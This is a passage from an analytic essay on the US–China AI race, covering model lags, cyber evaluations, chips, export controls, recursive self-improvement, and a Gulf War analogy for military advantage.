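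In cyberattack skills, the lag was shorter in the middle of 2026. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute regards the network attack as weaker evidence because it has few exercises of that kind. For most of 2025, it had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

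The institute also warns that these results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which came out in July, had not made that jump. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The models were also given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of them to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, and Kimi never did so. But Kimi completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, so a model that is well behind can still be dangerous to a poorly defended company.

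By late November the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the gap may reach nine months, now that Chinese companies find it harder to rent American chips abroad and to copy American models. It also cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Where the tests mislead

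Evaluators can compare only the models they can get. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Epoch AI leaves out any model without enough public benchmark results. Because the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, Epoch thinks it may underestimate the US lead. Chinese companies may hold models back as well, and Anthropic says they increasingly keep their best ones proprietary. The estimate is probably still too low, since a company that is behind has more reason to release its best models.

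Some models also do better on public tests than on other tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's suite it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list beforehand, so it did not pick benchmarks because DeepSeek did badly on them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6.

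Developers may have trained on material close to the public tests. They may also have used distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 does well in general but badly at writing exploits. This is plausible, but the test results alone do not establish it. Tests that no developer has seen should therefore get more weight.

Open models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Epoch's open category includes American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, and omits closed Chinese ones, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max. This made little difference in the spring of 2026, because Kimi K2.6, an open model, outscored Qwen 3.6 Max by 151.6 to 150.2. It mattered more in earlier years. Open models, which included American and French ones, lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, compared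 with an average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. If Chinese companies stop releasing their best models openly, the two measures will diverge again.

Nearly everyone who publishes an estimate has a stake in the result. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, says that American models are "at least several months ahead". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim that ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* reports and disputes. CAISI is part of the US government, and outsiders cannot repeat its tests on unpublished benchmarks. DeepSeek concedes a lag of roughly 3 to 6 months in its paper on V4, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out. That figure is a reasonable lower bound on the American lead because the admission goes against DeepSeek's interest.

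In general capability, released Chinese models were probably six to nine months behind American ones at the end of November 2026, though the American lead in unreleased models may be longer. The estimate of six to nine months matches what David Sacks claimed for the White House, but it is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028 and the two or three years in Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's military comparisons. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

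### Converting months into points and task lengths

Growth rates can convert a lag in months into a gap in index points or a ratio of time horizons. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a lag of m months equals 14 × m/12 points. If METR's 50% time horizon keeps doubling every four months, the leader's horizon is 2^(m/4) times the follower's. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the factor is 2^(m/7).

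| Lag | Index points | Horizon factor, doubling every 4 months | Horizon factor, doubling every 7 months | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 40 hours (4-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.7 | 2 | 1.5 | 20 hours |
| 7 months | 8.2 | 3.4 | 2 | 12 hours |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 8 hours |
| 12 months | 14 | 8 | 3.3 | 5 hours |
| 24 months | 28 | 64 | 11 | 38 minutes |

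The table shows why people who expect rapid progress care so much about a year or two. At the faster pace, a two-year lead is the difference between a system that can do a week's work and one that can do a task of about half an hour. The gap depends heavily on the pace, and if progress returns to its older average, the same two years make an 11-fold difference in task length.

A 64-fold difference in task length does not mean a 64-fold difference in power, wealth or intelligence. The limits of METR's measure also apply here, so at 99% reliability both models might still be confined to tasks of a few minutes. Nor does the factor show whether either model has passed the threshold for a particular capability. If a useful cyberattack takes a human expert 20 hours, a leader with a 40-hour time horizon and a follower with a 20-hour horizon can both manage it some of the time, so the leader gains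 little from its longer horizon. If the attack takes 100 hours, neither can do it dependably, and the leader may reach that point four months before the follower. The value of those four months depends on how the leader uses them.

The factor also leaves out how many copies of a model a country can run and what they cost. A country with a weaker model and many chips could run more copies than a country with a better model and few chips. According to UK AISI, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Claude attempt cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek attempts. DeepSeek got less far per attempt, and more attempts don't help if they all fail at the same step. But on tasks where luck matters and success is easy to recognise, 70 attempts could make up for a good deal of ability.

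### Chips, power, people and money

The American lead in compute is far larger than the lead in models. The most quoted estimate is that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic repeats both figures, which come from a December 2025 study that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. He called these assumptions very aggressive, so the 4% is closer to a ceiling than to a best guess. The 2% is less certain because it requires Nvidia's total to grow about fourfold in a year, enough to halve Huawei's share while Huawei's chip production doubles. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects a shortage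 of chip manufacturing capacity to limit the growth of AI compute for at least the next year.

Other estimates are lower still. Hudson Institute reports that the Institute for Progress, another think tank, expects the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s (an advanced Nvidia chip) from the United States in 2026 and 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts a year's output of Huawei's newest chips at 750,000, and at less than 1% of what its American competitors make. These two estimates count the whole American industry, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, whereas McGuire's counts only Nvidia. All three support the same conclusion about Chinese factories, and most of the people who produced or publicised them favour keeping chips from China.

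Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese developers use chips they bought earlier, licensed imports, smuggled chips and rented time on machines abroad. In November 2026 a House committee said that Washington had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters report listed by CFR. Some of these chips may not have been delivered, and they may be much weaker than a B300. But if all were delivered and each had only a fifth of a B300's computing power, together they would equal nearly 180,000 B300s, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's output for the whole year.

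Measures of what each side can use therefore show smaller ratios. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Anthropic cites "one study" that forecasts a ratio of roughly 11 to 1 if the United States tightened its restrictions, the policy Anthropic recommends. Anthropic doesn't say how the study arrived at that number, which is not an estimate of the present gap.

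A lead in compute does not produce a proportional lead in capability. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and came within 2 index points of it. Following takes less compute than leading, partly because the follower can learn from published methods and from the leader's outputs. Compute also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many users or agents it can serve, which benchmark scores do not measure.

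China is ahead in energy. Qian notes that it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap and plentiful power lets China run less efficient chips in larger numbers, but it currently has too few chips to use most of this advantage. The advantage would become important if Chinese factories began to produce good chips in quantity, or if American datacentres could not get connected to the grid.

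Talent is harder to assign to a country. China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, by Segal's account, and the United States attracts the best from around the world. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025, and people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top researchers in the United States that year. Qian adds that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. The small staff could be a weakness or, given how close DeepSeek has come to its American rivals, a sign of efficiency. China also publishes more of the leading research, with 41% of the top papers in Stanford's count. The American advantage in people depends on immigration, so American policy could reduce it faster than Chinese policy could.

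The United States has a very wide lead in private capital. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, and the 2026 edition of Stanford's index reports $285.9 billion. Z.ai, the first large Chinese AI developer to list its shares, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026, so a Chinese company with small sales can still raise money. Private investment figures exclude state funds, which have put tens of billions of dollars into Chinese AI and chips. They also measure spending rather than results. In Stanford's latest count, the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30, compared with 40 to 15 in 2024, so China narrowed the ratio even as American investment more than doubled.

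### Who belongs to each side

The free states' lead in models is the American lead. Europe produced three notable models in 2024. In chips, the United States depends on its partners. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, equipment and materials from Japan, and memory largely from South Korea. Figures for "American" computing power count all this work as American. If a war stopped production in Taiwan, or if the Netherlands or Japan stopped cooperating on controls, the United States could not maintain present output alone. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that want an advantage in some part of the industry so that they depend less on both Washington and Beijing. Their interests partly overlap with American ones.

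Computing power in the Gulf monarchies is the hardest to assign to either free or authoritarian states. American companies are building large datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both of which Freedom House rates as Not Free. The chips in them belong to the American total if counted by ownership, but to an authoritarian state's total if counted by location. China's total is similarly ambiguous, because Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Ownership and legal control are probably the better measure of the balance between the United States and China in peacetime. But the host country also matters to whether a democratic lead would protect civil rights, because its government can demand access to a datacentre, cut its power or seize it.

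## Judging whether a lead grows, holds or disappears

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A lead that short matters little unless it grows. People who expect it to become decisive think AI will soon do most AI research (recursive self-improvement), so that whoever has the best models will also improve them fastest. But Chinese developers have so far caught up with each new level of American capability within months, by means that range from reading published papers to using smuggled chips.

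### The mathematics of pulling away

If AI capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, a fixed lag between two countries keeps the ratio of their capabilities fixed. For example, if capability doubles every four months, a six-month lag makes the leader's capability 2.8 times the follower's, by the same formula as for time horizons. The ratio will still be 2.8 in two years if the lag and the doubling time stay the same.

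Recursive self-improvement changes this, because growth speeds up as capability rises. In the simplest version the percentage growth rate is proportional to x itself, so dx/dt = x², and the solution is

x = 1/(T − t),

where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula gives an infinite x. Nothing real becomes infinite, so something outside the formula must stop the acceleration before T. If the leader has r months left until T, a follower six months behind on the same curve has r + 6 months left, and the ratio between them is (r + 6)/r.

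| Leader's months until the limit | Leader's capability divided by follower's | Leader's next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 6 | 2 | 3 months |
| 1 | 7 | 2 weeks |

The lead in this model stays the same length in months. The follower goes through the same explosive growth half a year later, and catches up completely if the leader has hit a ceiling by then. The sevenfold advantage is therefore brief, and it matters only if the leader uses it to do something the follower can't later undo.

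The lead grows in months as well only if the follower's research runs more slowly at each level of capability, for example because it has fewer chips. Suppose the leader has 12 months left and the follower, on the same curve, would have 18. If the follower's research runs at half speed, it needs 36 months, and the lead grows from six months to 24. Anthropic makes a similar argument that an advantage in chips compounds, because more compute allows more experiments, the experiments produce better algorithms, and AI models increasingly run the experiments themselves.

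A runaway of this kind should be visible in the data, because each doubling would take half as long as the one before, for example four months, then two, then one. METR's time horizons have instead doubled roughly every four months since 2024, eight or nine times in all, and Epoch AI's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Both trends became steeper around 2024, but a trend with one bend is still much closer to the exponential case than to the runaway. However, the shape of a curve depends on the unit used to measure capability, and METR's error bars are so wide that the early part of an acceleration would be easy to miss.

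### What could hold the leader back

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would accelerate on its own. It depends on how much the flow of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and the number of researchers and chips stays the same. If the flow rises by less than 1%, growth slows and eventually fizzles out. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it rises by more than 1%, every improvement brings the next one sooner, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The curve x = 1/(T − t) is the case where the flow rises by 2%. When growth fizzles out, the ratio between leader and follower shrinks towards one even if the lag in months stays the same.

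In industries from farming to semiconductors, the response has been well below 1%, because researchers find the easier ideas first. AI adds a second loop, since better algorithms make better models and better models may find better algorithms. Even with both loops, a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if ideas become harder to find faster than the models improve.

When AI speeds up only part of a project, the remaining work limits how much faster the whole project can go, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 55% as long as before, which makes it 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review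 code as fast as Claude produces it.

The need for experiments is another likely constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Even a huge number of automated researchers would not help much without chips to test their ideas on. Nobody knows how far good thinking can replace experiments, and the main attempt to measure it was inconclusive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another constraint, the delay before an improvement in AI makes research faster. If a developer takes four months to train a model, test it and put it to work, the full cycle can happen only three times a year. Some improvements also soon reach a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, so an acceleration may be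 brief.

The acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in the near term for tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than for AI's abilities in general. A country could then pull far ahead on AI benchmarks while its factories and hospitals improved slowly.

The compute limit complicates the case for American leadership, because advocates of export controls often assume both that growth will be explosive and that chips are important, and evidence for one tends to count against the other. If chips limit research, a runaway is less likely, but the side with more chips gains steadily and restrictions on the other side's supply matter a great deal. If clever software can replace chips, progress could become explosive, but it could also do so on the chips that China already has. Both assumptions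 could be true to some extent, as in the half-speed example above.

### Evidence of feedback so far

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three factors is greater than one. They put the first, the return to research effort, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises as algorithms improve, about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The third is the increase in research effort that each extra index point brings, which must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for acceleration to sustain itself.

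Cunningham and colleagues estimate the third factor from Anthropic's models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. That averages 9% a point, well short of the threshold. A gain of 15% a point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think they very likely overestimate even the fourfold gain. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, and the calculation relies on guesses about how laboratories divide their spending. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

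Most of the evidence that the return is rising comes from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' success rate on a test of reproducing published research rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. It also reports that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures measure how much the companies use AI and how well it does on selected tasks. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and the hundredfold increase may have started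 from a very small share.

Anthropic's index of research led by Claude is closer to the question, but it has a similar weakness. The company put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its work to AI and still have to wait for the same experiments. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. METR's November estimate was higher, at about a doubling, but its plausible range includes values well below that.

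Even a true doubling could come from a one-off improvement in tools, after which progress would settle at the new pace. To show that the acceleration sustains itself, METR would have to find the pace rising again without more staff or chips. Forecasters did not expect even this much so soon. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Feedback now seems strong enough to shorten timelines for everyone with access to good models, but there is much less reason to think that it has already put the leader out of rivals' reach.

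### How followers catch up

Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind American developers, even though the Americans have had several times as much compute. Good engineering and published research have helped Chinese developers keep pace. A developer that knows a method works can skip most of the failed experiments, and it can use open-weight models directly.

Fewer of the best models are now open for followers to copy. By March 2026, six of the top ten models on Arena, a website where people vote on answers, were closed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. These percentages can't be converted into months of lead, but the trend is unfavourable to followers.

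Distillation works on closed models too. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. OpenAI and Google make the same complaint, and all three companies have an obvious interest in it. But a former ByteDance researcher described distillation as a shortcut that saves Chinese companies from building their own data.

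Distillation requires access to the leader's model. If an American company keeps its best system for its own research, outsiders cannot query it to train their own models. In a runaway, that internal system matters most. Distillation may therefore hold the gap steady for years and then stop working just when the leader starts to accelerate.

A follower could still catch up by stealing a model's weights, which anyone with enough chips can run. A successful theft would cut the lag to almost nothing in a day. In the accelerating model above, theft helps most near the end, when a follower six months behind would gain sevenfold. The thief would fall behind again if it lacked the chips to run many copies or develop the next version, but it could repeat the theft. If the AI Futures Project is right that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, keeping a lead depends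 as much on the security of a few companies as on their research.

Smuggling supplies China with chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the law and said the smuggling happened several steps down the supply chain. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, but it stopped selling to the company after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked.

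### Export controls since 2022

The United States has rewritten its export controls repeatedly, usually to close a gap in the previous version. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The limit on chips depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. The revision of October 2023 dropped that test and added one for performance density, which is computing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), officials wanted to prevent buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of the banned ones. The revision also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries.

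In December 2024, the US Commerce Department added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to its export controls and put 140 more organisations on its trade blacklist (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). Six weeks later, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy AI chips freely, China and other countries under an arms embargo could buy none, and dozens of countries in between had national quotas. The rule also restricted exports of model weights. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

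In the month the rule was announced, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models at a lower cost and alarmed investors. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that they had become even more important. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he estimated that DeepSeek had matched American models that were seven to ten months old. New methods regularly reduce the compute needed for a given result, so a cheaper model was to be expected, and a company with more chips can use the same methods to get better results.

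That reasoning is sound, but it makes the policy hard to refute, because supporters can treat Chinese success as a reason for stricter controls and Chinese failure as proof that the controls work. The size of the lag is a fairer test. Amodei put it at seven to ten months in January 2025, nearly the same as the present six to nine. The lead has not widened under the controls, and China has not caught up. Nobody can observe what the lag would have been without the controls, but given how much compute the Chinese laboratories lack, it could well have been shorter.

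In August 2025 Washington began letting Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* connects this decision with a meeting between Huang and President Trump. In December, Congress dropped a measure that would have given American buyers priority for chips, and weeks later the administration approved sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, for a 25% share. The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely* reports that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese datacentres was still near zero in August 2026 and that the company expected no change in the next quarter. A House committee says Washington approved nearly 900,000 chips, but few of them can have arrived by that August.

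Renting chips was a larger gap in the law, which covered their sale but not their remote use. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a datacentre anywhere in the world will provide a company headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a datacentre refuses to provide information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence.

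The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would take a little over seven months to complete the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for training Kimi K2.5. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model of that size at one site without a licence, but only slowly, and it could run smaller experiments at several unconnected sites. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, although the same chips can train language models. It abolishes the control on exports of model weights too, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but this makes little difference to theft because thieves would ignore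 a licence requirement anyway.

Congress is considering four bills that would go further. The Chip Security Act would make companies track the location of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chip-making equipment to China and servicing it there. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department regulate rentals directly. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences. Congress could do so only by joint resolution, which a president who favoured the sale could veto (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Several of the measures are in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, but in late November the House's version had nothing comparable.

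Nvidia has a clear interest in looser export controls, since it wants the Chinese market. At the hearing Huang also confirmed a $25 million donation towards President Trump's White House ballroom. The company has recently softened its position. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology and is now open to supporting some export limits. Anthropic and other American laboratories have the opposite interest, partly because controls leave more chips for them to buy.

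### Whether controls build up China's own chipmakers

Nvidia and AMD argue that the controls speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry. If Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they have to buy from Huawei, which gains the revenue and experience to improve. Investors also seem to expect Chinese chipmakers to grow. Shares in the chip designer Moore Threads rose by 500% on their first day of trading in December 2025, and shares in its competitor Cambricon had risen by 144% in a year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China despite objections* (2025). But investors can profit from mediocre chips in a protected market, so share prices are weak evidence that the chips are getting better.

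Anthropic replies that Beijing began its main self-sufficiency programmes years before the controls and has still made little progress on the hardest steps. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's own efforts. His company wants the chips, so he had a reason to say this.

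Two further points weaken Nvidia's argument. First, it applies to controls on chips, not on chipmaking equipment. A ban on chip sales gives Huawei more customers, but a ban on advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, limits how many good chips it can make for them. Banning chips but allowing the machines would be the worst combination for the United States, which is a reason to take the Match Act at least as seriously as the bills about Nvidia. Second, Nvidia needs permission from both governments to sell in China, and its sales there stayed near zero after Washington approved the H200. If Beijing is keeping American chips out, Huawei has a protected market whatever Washington decides.

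The remaining risk depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose controls slow Chinese AI now but lead China to mass-produce good chips in 2032 instead of 2034. If transformative AI arrives before 2032, the earlier chip production will not have hurt the United States. If it arrives in 2033, the controls will have helped China at the critical time.

Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and the upper end would be much harder to reach than the lower. If Chinese developers are seven months behind at the end of 2026 and 12 months behind two years later, they will have made 19 months' worth of American progress in 24 months. Better enforcement might slow them that much. A 24-month lag would mean they had made only seven months' worth, less than a third of the pace they have kept up since 2023 with controls in force throughout. That would take either a near-total loss of access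 to American chips and models, or the kind of runaway for which there is little evidence so far.

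## Judging whether a lead becomes military power

Chinese AI models are probably six to nine months behind American ones. Before that gap can affect a war, engineers have to turn better models into weapons, sensors or plans that the other side can't counter. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years would be decisive, and his main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991.

### The Gulf War comparison

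In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and he writes that the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. Yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his count, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

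These figures are mostly accurate. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), which is based on the first detailed histories of the war, gives 240 coalition dead out of 795,000 troops. Aschenbrenner's higher number probably includes accidents. Biddle also reports that six weeks of bombing destroyed about 48% of the Iraqi tanks and left about 2,000, so Iraq must have started with about 3,850 and lost about 1,850 from the air. The American VII Corps then destroyed as many as 1,350 on the ground, for a total of about 3,200 before counting those destroyed by other coalition forces. "More than 3,000" is therefore right, but roughly half of those tanks were destroyed before the 100 hours began. VII Corps, which did the heaviest fighting, lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, so a total of 31 coalition tanks is plausible. The claim about numbers is wrong for the theatre as a whole,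 where the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis, although it had no such advantage in several key battles.

The comparison also requires converting years of AI lead into years of military technology. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, or at least ten times the normal pace. At ten times, an AI lead of two or three years would give the 20 or 30 years' advantage in military technology that the coalition had. A one-year lead would give ten years, and the present lead of six to nine months would give five to seven and a half. These figures assume that factories can deliver new weapons as fast as AI can design them.

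### Skill and mistakes

Biddle disputes the lesson that Aschenbrenner and many others draw from the war. He argues that coalition technology produced such a one-sided result only because coalition troops were highly skilled and the Iraqis made serious mistakes.

His main evidence is the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. Nine American tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis were from the elite Republican Guard and fought back, but they had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles gave away their positions from thousands of metres away and did not stop American shells. Iraqi forward observers also failed to warn the crews, so many crews were out of their tanks. Some seem to have mistaken the first explosions for an air raid and run for the shelters.

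The US Army and a research institute built a computer simulation of the wider battle, which involved 68 American vehicles. They could then correct the Iraqi mistakes or remove American advantages and rerun it.

| Change to the historical battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get warning but stay badly dug in | about 2 |
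| Iraqis correct both mistakes | almost 50 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, Americans arrive strung out | more than 25 |

With all its technology, the American force lost more than 70% of its vehicles to a defender who made neither mistake, but hardly any to a defender who made just one. The thermal sights worked through the sandstorm but not through solid earth, so they could not detect tanks that stayed below ground until the Americans came close.

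Two comparisons outside the simulation support Biddle's argument. The US Marines attacked in tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights or modern armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training centre in California, American units with the newest tanks almost always lost mock battles to a highly practised opponent with simulated Soviet tanks. However, the simulation covers one battle in flat desert, and other scholars replied that either the technology or the skill alone would have been enough to win the war with few losses.

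If Biddle is right, a lead of one to three years would produce a rout against an army that makes frequent mistakes, but a war with heavy losses against one that doesn't. Nobody knows which kind of army China has, since it last fought a major war in 1979. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military writers noticed the need for better soldiers, but their main lesson from the 1991 war was about technology and getting the services to fight together. This suggests China may have undervalued training, as Biddle thinks American analysts did.

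AI might also supply some of the missing skill. The Iraqi mistakes were elementary, and a commander could have learned from a model well behind the frontier to dig in and to treat an observer's silence as a warning, though getting tired soldiers to do so takes training. The follower's AI may therefore be good enough to prevent the most damaging mistakes, unless the leader's AI can find and exploit subtler ones. Biddle wrote about better weapons and did not consider machines that plan campaigns, so his result is a weaker guide to superintelligence than to the AI systems of the next few years.

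### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably take away a country's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. He argues that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

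The attacker has to stop practically every warhead. If it stops each of n warheads independently with probability r, the chance that none gets through is rⁿ.

| Reliability per warhead | Average number that get through, out of 620 | Chance that none of 620 gets through | Chance that none of 34 gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.2 | 0.2% | 71% |
| 99.9% | 0.62 | 54% | 97% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% | 99.7% |

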